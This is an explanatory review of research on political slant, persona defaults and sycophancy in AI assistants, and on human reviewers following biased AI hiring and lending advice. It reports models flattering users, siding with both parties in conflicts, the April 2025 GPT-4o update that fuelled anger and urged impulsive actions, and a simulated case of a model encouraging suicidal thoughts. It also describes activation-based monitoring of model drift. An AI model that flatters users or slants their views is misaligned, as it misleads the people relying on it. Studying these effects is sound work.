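In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, but not in the control group. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, before the assistant could affect them. Those records would therefore allow a cleaner test than the 2023 experiment of whether people who agreed with the assistant and people who didn't were equally likely to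 notice its slant.

Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The team expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, as similar warnings have against misinformation. They warned some participants before writing and told others immediately afterwards, but neither group's attitudes shifted any less. "Nothing helped," the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

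A different kind of warning did work in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Beforehand, some participants saw a blank screen, some read that AI systems have biases which their developers try to correct, and the others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party. The strongest version of this last message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

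| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | n/a |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman and a politician | 0.86 | 28% |

Both partisan messages also reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice about bias did, which may help explain why the autocomplete warnings failed. As Naaman describes them, those warnings told people that the AI was biased, which is less alarming than hearing that it is biased against one's own party. The tasks also differed, since an autocomplete finishes the user's own sentence, while a chatbot that openly disagrees gives people something to argue with. Participants who saw the strongest message about the chatbot wrote more and argued more.

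Among people who read no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among those who read either partisan message, the difference between the parties was not statistically significant. DiGiuseppe and Robison had given the model the same instructions in every condition, so the change in perceived bias came from what people had read about the model. A developer that surveys users to measure slant will therefore partly measure the effect of what politicians and newspapers have been saying about AI, unless it hides which model wrote the answers, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did.

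### Perceived slant and slant in content

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured perceived slant, which is the lean that readers report, rather than skew in the text itself. They told FOX Business that their purpose was to assess how users perceive models in practice (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

The *Washington Post* later used their questions to measure content in newer models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul 2026). It asked for answers of at most 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*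 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in 57 per cent. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Another approach pressures the model to take a stance. Khetan and Khetan (2026) wrote 20 role-play scenarios for *PoliticsBench*, such as one about a union drive at work, in which this pressure builds over four stages. Three AI judges scored the replies from −100 (fully conservative) to +100 (fully liberal). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, but the judges also gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so zero is not a reliable neutral point.

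The three methods rank the same companies' models quite differently:

| Company | Perceived slant, 2025 | Short answers, 2026 | Role-play score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Furthest left | 80% left-only | +29.1 |
| xAI | Second furthest left | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more often left-only | −7.8 |
| Google | Close to neutral | Over 90% both sides | +28.4 |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | Nearly as far left as OpenAI | +37.3 |

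Some of this is due to different model versions, but the tasks also measure different things. Gemini's ordinary answers give both sides, which readers see as neutral, but a role-play that requires a decision can reveal a preference. xAI's Grok averaged slightly right of zero in the role-plays, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero.

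OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own measurements of political slant. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of political bias, and Anthropic tests for what it calls even-handedness. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall calls both efforts serious but objects that each company used its own models as judges. Hall also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Neither company accepted that the *Post*'s results reflect normal use. OpenAI said it could not replicate them, and Anthropic said that Claude usually has more room for context.

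*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's objection. Its author repeated the test with fewer restrictions, then dropped questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The author kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

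| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 80 per cent figure therefore comes mostly from the format and the choice of questions. But an answer can include both sides and still favour one. When AI judges scored the last set of answers for overall leaning, they rated 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5 per cent as solidly left. They rated 15.8 per cent of Claude's answers at least somewhat left of centre, and none as more than moderately left.

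In 2025, readers from both parties could see that an answer about the death penalty was one-sided if it gave only the case for abolition. An answer that gives both cases and then mildly favors abolition looks like a fair summary with a conclusion. If two-thirds of an assistant's answers end that way, a reader would have to tally the conclusions to notice the slant. Current models may therefore be more balanced than their predecessors, while their remaining slant is harder to detect.

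A political slant can influence people even when it is neither deliberate nor obvious. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read summaries of historical events written either by a chatbot with its default settings or by Wikipedia's editors. Those who read the chatbot's summaries then expressed more liberal opinions about labour strikes and about using school curricula to advance social justice.

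## Why does an assistant's own manner pass as neutral?

A persona default is the tone, confidence and character that an assistant shows when no one specifies them. It is present in every answer, whereas political slant can appear only when a question touches on politics. Someone who asks for help with an email to a landlord will typically get confident, friendly prose in the register of an educated professional. If someone describes a quarrel, the assistant will often tell them that their reaction makes sense. Most users would notice at once if an assistant wrote like a pirate, but few would think of its usual manner as a style.

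Researchers have mostly judged an assistant's manner by comparing it with either what the same person writes unaided or how other people answer the same request.

### Other people's opinions in an assistant's voice

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used people's unaided writing as the baseline. They gave 1,501 British adults three political propositions each from a pool of 100. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the rating, the bullet points or the whole paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

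Participants edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases and their own in 16 per cent, with no preference in the rest. Convenience can't easily explain this, because they had already written their own paragraph. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

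Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison left out cases where the writer preferred their own version, so it covered only AI text that people might have used.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI assistance (scale 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
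| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

Readers also took the AI-assisted writers to be better educated (odds ratio 5.3) and richer (odds ratio 4.4). If half of readers would place a writer above a certain level of education after reading the writer's own paragraph, an odds ratio of 5.3 means that about 84 per cent would do so after reading the AI version. Readers were also much more likely to think the writer was a native English speaker, and slightly more likely to think the writer was white.

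Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves and found that the impressions were less accurate with AI assistance. This suggests that the AI did not simply remove clumsy phrasing that had hidden what the writers were really like.

The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. Perceived confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unconfident in their own words, compared with 2.6 points for those who had seemed confident. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since a paragraph with an unusually low rating will tend to have a less extreme counterpart. But the overall standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

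Giving the models more of the writer's own text reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when a model had only the agreement rating and 4.8 when it had the full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it. The three models had similar average shifts, from 8.6 to 8.8 points, and no two shifted a quality significantly in opposite directions. A writer who tried a second assistant for comparison would therefore have found much the same manner. All three models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may write differently.

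### Not noticing and not minding

The writers did not want all of these changes. They rated how acceptable various effects of AI assistance would be on a scale from 0 to 100, giving an average of 80.8 to seeming clearer but only 35.0 to seeming more politically extreme. They still approved text that had both effects.

Röttger and colleagues considered two explanations. Writers might not know that AI can change how they come across, or they might accept the change in return for better writing. To find out, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and warned some of them before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the versions. Some warnings mentioned effects that writers dislike (such as seeming more extreme), some mentioned effects they like (such as seeming clearer), and some mentioned both. No warning significantly changed how often writers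 edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The result does count against the idea that people would behave differently if they knew what AI tends to do. But each group had fewer than 200 writers, who made three choices each, so the experiment could easily have missed a five-point fall in preference. The warning also described AI writing in general, so a writer could believe it without seeing how it applied to the paragraph on the screen. Similarly, Hegarty's participants knew that people overlook whiteness but had little idea how to check for it.

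The changes would also have been hard to see because they were small. The average gain in confidence is about a third of the standard deviation among unaided paragraphs, and a writer comparing a single pair of texts could easily mistake it for better phrasing. A stronger test would show writers how readers rated both of their paragraphs and then let them choose again.

A third experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, provides better evidence of a trade-off. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the AI from making opinions seem more extreme. They first added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. The shift in extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, which was not statistically significant.

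They then tried reranking, in which the AI wrote several candidate paragraphs and a program picked one. Two reward models, trained on the earlier ratings, predicted where readers would place each candidate on the 0 to 100 scale of agreement, and where they would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The program calculated

δ = |predicted stance of candidate − 50| − |predicted stance of writer's own text − 50|

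and chose the candidate with the smallest penalty, which was 0.688 × δ for candidates more extreme than the writer and 0.448 × |δ| for more moderate ones. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to each kind of change. For example, if the writer's own text would come across as 70, a candidate at 78 has a penalty of 5.5 and one at 60 has a penalty of 4.5, so the program would pick the second even though it is further from the writer's position.

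Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6 per cent, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8 per cent of cases, compared with 58.9 per cent without reranking. The less extreme paragraphs also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI versions did. Readers' impressions of these qualities were correlated, with a correlation of 0.60 between seeming extreme and seeming confident. Writers could apparently tell that something they valued was missing, although the different way the AI produced the candidates may explain some of the fall in preference.

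Writers therefore seem to have accepted some of the distortion because they liked what came with it, and to have overlooked some of it. The matching account explains little here, because the AI versions departed from the writers' own paragraphs, which were the reference.

The differences also affected readers' behaviour. In a trust game, 802 people each received 20p per round and could pass any of it to a paragraph's writer, knowing that the amount would triple and that the writer could return some. They passed 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unaided paragraphs. Both advantages were largest for the pairs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most. Röttger and colleagues attribute the advantages to distortion, but the AI also changed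 impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the advantages could also arise because weak paragraphs are easy to improve on.

### Agreement that sounds objective

A sycophantic assistant agrees with users too readily. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured GPT-5.4-mini's default sycophancy by comparing the model with versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On three sets of two-answer opinion questions, the default version chose the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

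| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| Default | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 9% |

For the middle column, Naveed and Fain gave the model 1,591 conflicts, each told once from either side. The default version sided with both people in 392 of them. Each person could have found their verdict reasonable, and only someone who saw both verdicts would know that they contradicted each other. Feedback on people's work has the same problem. Excluding ties, the default version's feedback was more positive in 95 per cent of comparisons when a user said "I really like" a poem or an argument than when they didn't. The user can't see the cooler feedback they would have got without the remark. The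 aggregation account describes this situation.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also found the objective version less respectful. Their ratings of the default did not differ significantly from those of the openly sycophantic versions. The objective instructions may also have made the model colder, and the experiment did not separate tone from agreement, so the results don't prove that people dislike accuracy.

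Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about bias in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, a version instructed to affirm their views, or a version instructed to question them. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The later experiments used newer models and added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics.

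People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking to the sycophantic chatbots also made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. In the third experiment, which separated facts from validation, one-sided facts caused the change in opinions, while validation made the conversations enjoyable.

This strongly supports the matching account, because both chatbots were instructed to take a side, and people recognised the bias only when it went against their own views. Some of the difference may still come from tone, since a chatbot that questions someone's beliefs is more obviously arguing.

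The same thing can happen with personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the responses higher in quality and trusted the model more.

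Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports in an appendix that 7 per cent of people's written reflections on the sycophantic model mentioned objectivity, compared with 8 per cent for the disapproving one. The difference was not significant. Stanford University (2026), where most of the team work, took the equal rates as a sign that users could not tell when an AI was too agreeable. The reflections are weak evidence for that, because more than nine in ten didn't mention objectivity. The disapproving model wasn't neutral either, so the equal rates show only that people called two slanted advisers objective about equally often. Rathje and colleagues' results are better evidence, because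 their participants rated bias directly.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues bears on the deference account. They showed 801 people replies written by an AI, but told half of them that a person had written the replies. That half rated the replies higher for trust and quality, yet the sycophantic replies swayed both groups' judgement about equally. Special trust in machines therefore can't explain why flattery works.

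### Do users allow for flattery?

People know that assistants flatter. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng and colleagues' team, told Stanford University that users don't realise how the flattery affects them. Knowing about the effect may not protect them much anyway. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, recounts a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Players who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played still felt better about themselves, and thought the computer more competent, than players who got generic feedback.

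But users may correct for flattery when they make decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or deciding how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

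The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. People who used a more sycophantic version converged less, and found it less useful and less enjoyable.

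Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Flattery would then mislead them only if it exceeded the usual level or if they hadn't learned what that level is. Consistent with this, convergence was weaker among people who used AI less than once a week.

This need not conflict with the finding that flattery made people surer they were in the right, because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no adviser. A chatbot can improve a decision by mentioning things the person overlooked and still be less useful than one that disagrees when it should. People who are stuck on a problem may also not know how much to discount a chatbot's advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices debugged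 machine-learning systems with an assistant's help. When the assistant was highly sycophantic, they relied on it too much and did poorly, and most said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If users get used to a certain amount of flattery, a sudden increase should be easier to notice than a steady excess. OpenAI caused such an increase by accident when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

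The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
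| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The trial with users drew on many conversations, but it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial. Evidently, seeing many outputs is not enough if the test measures the wrong thing.

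Only the expert testers noticed anything, and even they did not call it sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI then chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which was as much a failure to act on a warning as a failure to notice. OpenAI has since said it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

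Withdrawing the update removed the increase in flattery, but not the flattery users were already used to. Cheng and colleagues later gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live experiment, and both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the model the researchers had instructed to do so. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

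### The assistant character inside a model

Some researchers look for the assistant's character in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They assume that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters from its training text, and that developers then train it to play one of them, the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that further training on stories about human characters could pass those characters' traits to the assistant. A reviewer who checked only the instructions about tone would miss traits acquired this way.

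*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped where the assistant sits among other characters in three open models. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role. The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models, with consultants, reviewers and analysts towards one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. The default assistant was very close to the professional end. The traits nearest to it included "calm" and "methodical" in one model and "diplomatic" and "supportive" in another, similar to how British readers perceived the AI-assisted writers.

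The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average activity as the default assistant and its average activity in the other roles. Lu and colleagues use it to detect when a model drifts out of character. Drift happened most in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within the normal range along the axis reduced such responses.

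However, the axis measures distance from the default, so it would miss a skew in the default itself. An assistant that flatters everyone in its usual voice would look normal. Researchers can also find directions for single traits. *Story Imprinting* cites work in which a direction for sycophancy tracked how a model changed with prompts and further training. A developer could use that direction to monitor a default, but only after someone had decided that sycophancy was worth measuring.

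The default manner is also hard to switch off by assigning the model a different character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes internal features that produce the assistant's typical traits when researchers strengthen them. These features were active 82 per cent of the time on average when the model answered as itself and 57 per cent when it played another role, but almost never when it wrote a story. An assistant's answers in another role may therefore be a poor baseline for judging its usual manner. Fiction from the same model might be a better one, although an auditor would have to allow for the ordinary differences between stories and advice.

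## Do human reviewers stop biased recommendations or follow them?

Many employers and banks use software to recommend decisions but leave the final choice to an employee. If the recommendations are skewed, that employee is the last person who can prevent someone from being denied a job or a loan because of it. The three accounts lead to different predictions about what the reviewer will do. Under matching, reviewers accept a skew that fits their own views and resist the opposite one. Under deference, they accept both. Under aggregation, they can't tell from a single case that the recommendations are skewed.

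### Advice with a warning attached

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct an AI they knew was biased (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The applicants were 528 real Italians and Germans who, in early 2023, added up rows of numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan they would repay. The researchers then trained models that used age, education, income and a short interview score to predict who would do well. The "fair" version used only these, while the "generic" version also used sex and nationality, and gave men and Germans better grades.

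Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if the person they picked had added quickly or repaid generously. About a third decided alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and checked that they had understood. Each applicant's profile also showed a separate grade for every characteristic. A professional might see a plus sign beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female", and so could notice the skew without reviewing many cases.

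The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. But they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This cost them money, as lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 points per loan and would have got 120 by following its advice.

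This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time over an otherwise similar man. The fair AI removed this preference, but not German professionals' preference for Germans. With the generic AI, male professionals went from favouring women to favouring men, and Italian applicants were chosen less often.

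A reviewer can therefore overrule an AI often and still pass on its skew. Suppose an AI recommends the man in every mixed pair, and a reviewer follows it 55 per cent of the time. The reviewer rejects the advice in 45 cases out of 100, which looks like independent judgement, but men still get 55 of the jobs. It takes about 780 decisions to distinguish 55 per cent from 50 reliably, and each professional made 12, so they had no way to detect the AI's influence in their own choices. How much they said they had relied on the AI was also unrelated to how closely they had followed it.

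Some professionals may not have wanted to resist the biased recommendations. On average, they rated choosing people by sex or nationality in this task as between "rarely" and "sometimes" acceptable. The generic AI was also the more accurate of the two, so those who cared mainly about picking good performers had a reason to use it. The 13 professionals interviewed afterward generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness.

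### Did people favour advice that suited them?

Before choosing, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, so the experiment can also test the matching account. According to the abstract of the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), people's preferences affected their choices equally with and without an AI, but according to its conclusion, people followed the generic AI more often when it favored the kinds of applicant they preferred.

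The full report's analysis supports the abstract. A hypothetical example shows how the other impression could arise. Suppose that, without AI, someone who prefers men picks the man in 60 per cent of mixed pairs, and someone who prefers women picks him in 40 per cent. An AI that always recommends the man then raises both rates by five percentage points, to 65 and 45 per cent.

| | Picks the man without AI | If the AI moves both people equally | If people follow only advice that suits them |
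|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers men | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Prefers women | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Gap between them | 20 points | 20 points | 30 points |

In the middle case, the advice moves both people by the same amount, although the first looks more receptive because they agree with the AI 65 per cent of the time and the second only 45 per cent. If people followed advice selectively, the gap between them would widen when the AI was present. Gaudeul and colleagues compared these gaps for sex, nationality and the other characteristics, and found no consistent difference between people with an AI and people without one.

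That is only modest evidence against the matching account, because when advice shifts choices by only a few points, it is hard to detect whether it shifts one group more than another. One comparison also supports the account, since the generic AI's preference for men affected male professionals more than female ones. On nationality, Gaudeul and colleagues write in one passage that the AI's preference for Germans moved Italians more, and in the next that it moved Germans more, so that comparison isn't usable as evidence either way.

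The same analysis suggests that the unbiased AI did not often help people discriminate, though it could have. Suppose an employer will hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man, and she is one point better. If the AI accurately reports her lead, the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer might have overestimated her lead and hired her. If this had happened often, preferences would have affected choices more with the unbiased AI than without it, but they did not.

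### Officials and stereotypes

"Selective adherence" is public administration researchers' term for the tendency to follow advice that fits one's stereotypes. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

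In the first study, with 605 people, participants followed advice from the algorithm no more than advice from the expert. In the second, with 904, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and from a person. The effect of the teacher's ethnicity did not reappear in the third study, of 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. The publicity may have made officials more careful.

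The second study supports the matching account, and the first two studies both count against the idea that people especially trust machines. But the problem in the invented example applies here too. Someone who expects a minority teacher to do badly will tend to agree with a prediction of bad performance whether or not it influenced them. Similarly, in research cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition, but they may have made the same decisions without it. To show that people give more weight to advice they like, researchers have to know what those people would have decided without the advice.

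People sometimes go against an AI's advice instead of deferring to it. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes a hiring experiment, set in Germany, in which participants without AI chose foreign candidates fairly often. When the AI recommended a foreign candidate, participants became less likely to choose that person. The researchers attributed this to a dislike of taking advice from algorithms.

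### Following the AI in both directions

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed the AI's recommendations much more closely. They gave 528 Americans from an online panel a job description, five résumés and four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, so the researchers could identify and discard answers from participants who weren't paying attention. They also removed trials affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios.

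Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. Each participant first chose without AI, then saw three lists with simulated recommendations, which were neutral on one list, moderately biased on another and severely biased on the third. Wilson and colleagues took the moderate bias from the preferences of three real language models. They also reversed it to see how people would respond to a bias that current models don't have.

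| AI's recommendations | Favoured white candidates, high-status jobs | Favoured white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

Common American stereotypes link white people with high-status jobs, such as sales engineer, and other groups with low-status ones, such as housekeeper. When a severe bias fitted these stereotypes, participants followed it 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and 86 per cent for low-status ones. When it contradicted them, the figures were 91 and 85 per cent. Participants' own associations between race and status, which the team measured with a reaction-time test and a questionnaire, did not help predict their choices. Under the matching account, both the fit with common stereotypes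 and participants' own associations should have made a difference.

The Americans' 90 per cent and the European professionals' 55 per cent are roughly comparable, because in both experiments people who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about half the time. The most likely reason the Americans followed the AI so much more closely is that their candidates were equally good. They had about a minute for each of four résumés and no grounds for choosing between them, so they lost nothing by taking the two that the AI suggested. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just listed which of these mattered to them. The professionals were also choosing within their own line of work, while most of the Americans had little or no experience of hiring.

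The experiment also had no group that received the same recommendations from a person, so it shows that people followed advice whichever way it was biased, but not that they did so because it came from an AI. The Dutch studies suggest that a human expert might have had a similar effect.

Participants also could not easily have recognised the bias. Each saw only one severely biased list, which recommended two candidates. An AI that ignored race and picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both white ones one time in six. So the skew was real across the experiment but barely visible to any one participant, as the aggregation account describes.

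### Race on the résumé

Wilson and colleagues used names and student societies to show a candidate's race. A black candidate might have been treasurer of the Black Student Union, while a white candidate had been treasurer of the Student Union. The researchers left out the word "white" because it could have suggested white supremacist groups, and because Americans usually assume that someone is white unless told otherwise, a point for which they cite *Marked Personas*. White candidates did belong to an ethnic society, such as an English American heritage club, but the researchers explicitly named race only for the other candidates.

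The experiment therefore relied on participants to treat white as the unmarked default. There was probably no better option, since listing a White Student Union would have caused a larger problem. When the AI recommended only black candidates, its choices shared a printed label, whereas a set of only white candidates shared just the lack of one. Judging by Hegarty's game with film stars, the bias toward black candidates should be much easier to spot. Participants may have spotted it more often, but they didn't resist it any more than the bias toward white candidates.

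It is hard to say what participants noticed, because they rated the quality and importance of the recommendations but were not asked whether the recommendations had favoured anyone. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias had shifted choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when it fitted stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise and discount a familiar prejudice more easily. The matching account predicts the opposite, that people are more likely to miss a bias that agrees with common assumptions. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who had ignored the recommendations for some other reason would also have called them unimportant.

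Noticing the bias seems to help in some settings. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), tested 260 people with recommendations that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. According to Wilson and colleagues, people relied on the recommendations less when they noticed the bias. The researchers had told the European professionals about the bias, but this made no difference to them. This may be because people who spot discrimination unprompted already care about it.

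### Happy white faces and sad black ones

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) asked people directly about bias in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*. In three experiments, 769 people looked at photographs used to train an AI that recognises emotions, and said whether they thought the AI treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that the happy faces in the first experiment were mostly white and the sad faces mostly black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third used both of these sets, versions with the races swapped, and a balanced set, and recruited equal numbers of black and white participants.

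In all three experiments, most people reported no bias. Sundar told Penn State that they missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". This is a problem for the aggregation account, because showing people the examples together was evidently not enough when nobody had counted them or pointed out what to compare.

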